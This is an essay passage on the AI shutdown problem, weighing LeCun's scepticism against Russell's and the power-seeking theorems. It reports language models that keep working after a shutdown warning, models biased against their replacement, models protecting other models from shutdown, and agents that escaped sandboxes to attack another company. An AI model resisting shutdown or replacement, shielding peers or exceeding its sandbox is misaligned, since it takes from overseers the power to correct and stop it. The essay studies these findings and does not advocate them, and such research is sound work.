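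*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a perfectly rational human may not be enough to make a machine defer when the two see different things. For example, a robot that knows that what looks like smoke in the kitchen is only steam may do better by disabling its switch than by leaving the decision to someone who thinks there is a fire. If the human sees everything the robot sees, the robot can always defer.

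The philosopher David Thorstad thinks a request to shut down can itself change what a machine prefers. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat what he finds on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, a machine learns from a shutdown request that carrying on might be disastrous. Like Russell's proposal, this works only if the machine cares what people want. The coffee robot would learn from the request only that q had gone up.

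Another approach is to make a machine indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid while showing no preference between short and long games, and the agents learned to do this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this indifference makes the agents less useful, because they choose the short game about as often as the long one even when the long one offers far more coins.

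### Theorems about power

The coffee robot is one example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He argues that most intelligent agents will probably pursue a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, because these help with so many final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the idea precise in terms of what an agent with randomly generated goals would probably choose.

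Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's essay for the view that such fears come from treating machines as human. They study agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. For example, if an agent can end up permanently in one of three states (shut down, in the kitchen or in the garden), there are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so a patient agent stays on in the other four. With a hundred such states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one out of every hundred assignments.

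Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. In many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open, and shutdown removes them all. Their theorems cover optimal behaviour, which real systems rarely achieve. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

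Designers do not choose reward functions at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so counting reward functions is an unreliable way to predict what a machine will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. If that prediction is good, engineers have an easy way to make machines harmless. It may instead be bad because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, but then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

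Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the theory. They assume that an agent learns a reward function that works in the situations it met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. In some new situations, most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that agents learn more from training than this assumption allows. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either.

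J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, gets weaker results from random goals. *Instrumental Divergence* imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Given two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or the decision has several stages, three biases can appear: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

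None of these is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. She will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. He finds preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, the one that would make a machine resist LeCun's updates. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even that, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

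Gallow also points out that a machine sent to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by stopping to gather resources. He is right, but nobody in his example is about to switch the machine off. If somebody might, and the machine can prevent it without setting back its errand, Russell's calculation applies again. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues similarly against Gallow that the incentive to prevent human override does not depend on how goals are distributed, though its size remains an open question.

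The strength of a reason to resist matters because most agents have several goals, and the others can outweigh it. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems do not show whether training gives machines similar scruples.

### Tests on language models

LeCun objected in the thread that no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Researchers have since tested language models that can run commands on a computer. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, run by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. Each model solved a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it was told that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted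 a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. That may explain the rise in Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, reported in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

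A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. The team's write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, counts the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
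| To allow shutdown if a warning appeared | 84% |
| That shutdown came before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The DeepMind team concluded that the model was trying to finish its task and did not know which instruction took priority. In a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle. The team does not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thinks this test is too sensitive to wording to reveal one.

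A commenter under the post replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. This seems right, and the results fit the coffee robot example well. The model resisted while shutdown would keep it from finishing the task and stopped resisting once the task was done, as LeCun's first answer predicts. A clear instruction also outweighed the motive, as a large enough charge c would. The tests count against a survival instinct, which Russell never claimed. They also show that an unclear instruction can leave the kind of gap that worries Mallah, though in a setting where, as Thorstad notes, resisting did no significant harm.

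Other researchers have asked models about being replaced. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test in which a model judges a proposed software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), a model shows bias if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement.

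In a version with real models' benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted nearly any challenger in 51% to 100% of cases, including some with weaker results. This looks more like one model favoring its own brand and another deferring too readily than a shared drive to survive. Such choices are also weak evidence of motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which uses a similar forced choice, cautions that choosing to stay on does not show that a model has a self-preservation objective.

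Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had found models acting to keep other models from being shut down. An earlier Google DeepMind study had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, said her team's prompts had not stressed it. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported the team's suggestion that the models might be copying the way people protect one another. Whatever the cause, this behavior complicates LeCun's plan to have AI systems police other AI systems.

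The most sceptical account is Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, from April 2026. It looks at a test that Geoffrey Hinton seemed to describe as evidence that a chatbot did not want to be shut down. The researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered, so on this reading the chatbot was playing a role they had given it. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

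The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered in Quanta Magazine that a person asked to get a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. But people have many other goals that hold them back, while Russell's robot has only one. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a system can care about survival only if it has something like a body that it must constantly maintain. Like LeCun and Zador, he ties the will to live to biology, but the coffee robot blocks its off switch only to get the coffee, without any will to live. Mitchell herself said that AI systems given access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic damage even if they were only role-playing.

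## Whether it was too early to ask

LeCun set aside Fridman's question about HAL because nobody in 2019 knew how to build such a machine. He gave more precise reasons in the Facebook thread. Engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, he argued, and it then does its task "with no regards to the objective", so it cannot spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. He acknowledged that some programs could find new strategies, but only in games and simple simulations, and said they learned too inefficiently for the real world. Until somebody had a hint of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbially pointless dispute.

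Russell answered that people can judge a plan before they know how anyone will carry it out. The plan he meant, which he called the standard model of AI, is to give a machine a fixed, known objective and keep making it better at achieving that objective. If the objective omits something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage to what was omitted, whatever technique made it capable. Bengio agreed with LeCun that much about future AI was unknown but didn't think it was too early to start.

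Russell's answer works better as a warning than as a guide to fixing the problem. An engineer can reject a dam plan that has no spillway before anyone has chosen a site, but she can't size the spillway until she knows the river. LeCun's objection is somewhat persuasive against detailed work on safeguards for unknown machines, but it does little to weaken the warning.

LeCun also came close to answering his own objection that the question was too abstract. About an hour after raising it, he sketched a design for an autonomous machine, including its objective, and listed a misaligned objective among the ways the machine could fail. He could fairly have said that this was only a sketch, because nobody knew how to build the most important part, the world model.

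### What machines could not yet learn

A world model predicts the world's next state from its present state and an action. LeCun hoped machines would learn one much as babies do, mostly by watching. His method was self-supervised learning, which needs no labels from people.

LeCun's example on the Lex Fridman Podcast was a language system that takes about a dozen words of text with 15% of them removed, or roughly two words, and predicts the missing ones. It assigns a probability to each of the 100,000 or so words in its dictionary, and the probabilities add up to 1. For "the cat chased the ___ into its hole", it might give "mouse" 0.7 and "rat" 0.2. Training then raises the probability of the correct word. Models that write text learn in the same way, except that they always predict the next word.

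Video has no such dictionary. A patch of 10 by 10 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can look 256^100 different ways, a number with 241 digits. Nobody knew how to make a system spread its probabilities usefully over so many possibilities, and a system that must make a single prediction produces a blur. Suppose a pixel will be white (1) if LeCun turns his head left and black (0) if he turns it right, and both are equally likely. A guess of 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while a guess of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Training therefore favours grey, which is wrong either way, and a machine cannot plan with such blurred predictions.

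Without world models, machines had to learn by trial and error, which was very slow. LeCun said that the best methods needed about 80 hours to play an Atari game as well as a person does after 15 minutes. A system for the strategy game StarCraft had played the equivalent of 200 years against itself to beat people on a single map with a single type of player. He thought a car learning this way would have to drive for millions of hours, kill thousands of pedestrians and run off a cliff several times before it learned not to. People have known since they were eight or nine months old that things fall, and most learn to drive in 20 to 30 hours without an accident.

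These figures explain why LeCun did not expect capable robots soon. They are weaker evidence of how capable a machine can become with enough practice, since by his own account the game systems ended up better than people. Slow learning is an obstacle mainly where practice is expensive or dangerous, as on a road, and matters much less where a computer can practise cheaply and check the results, as when writing software.

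### A design with an objective in it

LeCun's machine has four parts:

- a **hardwired objective**, which scores how good or bad the machine's state is
- a **critic**, which learns to predict what the hardwired objective will say later
- a **world model**
- a **planner**, which looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost

He compares the hardwired objective to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that he says compute how content a person is. A person keeps her hand out of the fire because the critic predicts the pain before she feels it. LeCun regards fear as this kind of prediction, so he thinks autonomous machines will have emotions.

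He gave Fridman no formula, but the parts fit together like this:

choose a₀, a₁, …, a₍T−1₎ to minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s₍t+1₎ = W(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the machine's action, W is the world model, and C is the cost that the objective and critic assign to a state. The machine simulates sequences of actions in its world model, adds up the predicted costs of each, and carries out the sequence with the lowest total. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

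A hypothetical kitchen robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. Its objective is to minimize a penalty of 1 for every second plus 1,000 for burning somebody. The direct route takes 10 seconds, with a 2% chance that a toddler runs into the pan, so its expected penalty is 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30. The robot takes a safe 25-second detour instead, because its penalty is only 25.

LeCun told Fridman that such a machine can be stupid in three ways, and each of them can send the robot past the toddler:

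1. Its world model is wrong. If it puts the risk at 1% instead of 2%, the direct route seems to cost only 20.
2. Its objective is not aligned with what people want. If the designer forgot to charge for burns, the direct route costs 10. LeCun says the human equivalent is a psychopath.
3. Its planner fails. The model and objective are right, but the robot never finds the detour.

Ordinary progress in AI should reduce the first and third kinds of stupidity, because engineers who want a more capable machine will improve its predictions and its search. The same progress can worsen the second kind, value misalignment. If a robot's objective includes no penalty for burns, a better planner will find more shortcuts that take it past toddlers and risk burning them.

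LeCun developed the sketch into a long position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, in June 2022. He added modules for perception and short-term memory, and a "configurator" that prepares the other modules for the task at hand. The cost of a state is now a hardwired intrinsic cost, which learning cannot change, plus the critic's prediction. One of the drives he suggests for the intrinsic cost makes the machine feel "good" when it perceives joy in people nearby.

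The paper also proposes a way to avoid the blurry videos, which LeCun explains in *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024). He and his colleagues had spent about ten years training systems to reconstruct missing parts of videos and images, with what he calls "complete failure". In the new method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns the full input into a shorter, more abstract description. The system then learns to predict that description from a description of a damaged copy of the input. If the encoder leaves out the texture of a carpet, the system doesn't have to predict it. The main difficulty, discussed in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is that an encoder can make prediction trivially easy by describing every input the same way.

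### Byrnes's objection and the guardrails

Once LeCun had published a design, critics could ask what its objective should be. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, asked this in May 2023 in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that a machine built this way might be controllable and kind, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper has a few brief suggestions but no detailed argument that they would produce such a machine. Byrnes expects that a machine built on them would not care about human welfare and would have reasons to escape control, gain power and deceive people.

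For example, a machine with a drive to perceive joy can lower its cost by making people happier, but also by drugging them, or by surrounding itself with cheerful people and avoiding anyone who is ill. According to Byrnes, nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a machine to be controllable or kind and also clever enough to be useful. He thinks researchers already know enough to start on the problem, contrary to LeCun's complaint that it is too early.

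LeCun's answer to worries of this kind is to build guardrails into the AI's objective. In the 2024 interview he agreed with critics that language models are "not controllable". He said that what he calls objective-driven AI would be different, because it would produce every answer or action by optimising an objective that can include rules for each plan. The guardrails would include obeying humans, except when that hurts other humans. When Fridman remarked that he had heard this before, LeCun replied "Maybe in a book", a reference to Asimov's laws of robotics. Five years earlier, he had told Fridman that those laws were impractical.

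Guardrails of this sort have an advantage over training a language model to behave. LeCun and Manyika discuss how developers fine-tune language models on the more common questions, which leaves out endless unusual ones. A guardrail in LeCun's design also checks plans made in situations that nobody foresaw. In the kitchen, it could reject any plan with more than a tiny predicted chance of a burn, however much time the plan saved.

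But the check is only as good as the machine's ability to recognise harm, and searching through many plans is likely to expose its errors. Suppose the planner considers a million plans, of which 10,000 would hurt somebody, and the guardrail catches 99.9% of those. Ten harmful plans get through. If harmful plans tend to be quicker, one of the ten may well score best among the remaining plans, and the planner will choose it. If the planner searched a hundred times as many plans, a thousand harmful ones would get through. So a machine can be dangerous even if its guardrail is right about nearly every plan, and a better planner makes this more likely. JEPA may add to the difficulty, because an encoder that drops unpredictable details could drop some that matter for recognising harm.

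LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, that guardrails would sometimes be wrong, and that engineers would then correct them. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting them slightly wrong would kill everybody. He compares AI to the turbojet, which became extremely reliable over decades without a separate field of turbojet safety, because a better engine is also a safer one. The comparison holds for bad predictions and bad planning, but it fails for a machine with the wrong objective, such as the kitchen robot, which becomes more dangerous as it gets better.

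LeCun's design also fits Russell's standard model more clearly than language models do. His machine would search for the plan that best serves an explicit objective, as Russell's coffee robot does. Developers first train language models to imitate text, and any goals the models have come from that and from later training.

### Text and agents since 2019

LeCun expected self-supervised learning to transform AI, and it did, but through text instead of video. He tells Manyika he had not expected its main success to be in language and was surprised how well simple prediction works there. In 2019 he told Fridman that language systems had a shallow understanding of text and would need some grounding in the real world to reach human-level intelligence.

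He still thinks so, and in 2024 he supported it with a calculation. A language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes by sight, some fifty times as much as the text. Fridman objected that text is compressed, so a machine may learn far more from a byte of it than from a byte of vision. The comparison doesn't show how much a machine can learn from text, because nobody knows how many of the child's bytes are useful.

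Later developments support each of them in different areas. Models trained mainly on text now prove theorems that mathematicians could not. LeCun acknowledged in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

The thread's claim about autonomy has held up less well. Today's agents are language models that run commands, browse the web and work towards a goal over many steps. Developers train these models largely in advance, as LeCun said of the systems of 2019, but the models have still found strategies that nobody intended.

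In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he told Forlini. He calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames poor human oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

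He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the break-in. But if the agents did what they had been asked to do and still attacked another company, their task lacked a constraint that its designers took for granted. That is how LeCun defined value misalignment when Fridman asked him about HAL. The incident also weakens the turbojet comparison, since engineers can usually run a faulty engine on a test stand without damaging another company, while these agents reached one even though they were supposed to be in sandboxes.

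### Driverless cars

In 2019, LeCun said the closest thing to a driverless car was Waymo's service in Phoenix, where the weather is good and the roads are wide. Waymo had mapped the area in advance and fitted its cars with sensors too expensive for ordinary buyers. He expected cars to rely more and more on learning in the long run.

By 2026 he was applying a stricter test of self-driving than a service in one well-mapped city. He points out in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) that nobody has built a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. That remains true, and it is good evidence that machines learn about the physical world inefficiently, but weaker evidence that they will be safe, because an agent can break into a computer even if it learns more slowly than a teenager.

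### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Kahn (2026) quotes him in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* as saying that the AI industry is "completely LLM-pilled" (LLMs are large language models) and that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. Hassabis also thought that today's systems were nowhere near it, but estimated that it would take five to ten years. In 2024 LeCun had told Fridman that it would take at least a decade and probably much more. By April 2026 he thought that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path.

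LeCun said in a lecture that almost no present agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). This is the first of his three kinds of stupidity, and world models are a sensible remedy for it. If AMI Labs succeeds, its machines will make fewer accidental mistakes, and their actions will depend more on their objectives.

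LeCun still considers an AI takeover science fiction. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that no all-powerful machine can suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields. He added that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, showing more confidence in fine-tuning than he had when he spoke to Fridman and Manyika. He thinks today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. But software is a large exception, because a machine that is good at it can attack other machines.

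Present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, but that is reassuring only while it stays true, and AI companies, including LeCun's own, are working to make AI more capable. In 2019 LeCun could say that there was no machine to ask about. Agents now act in the real world, and their limits are part of what keeps people safe, so people need to know how to set a machine's objective before those limits disappear.
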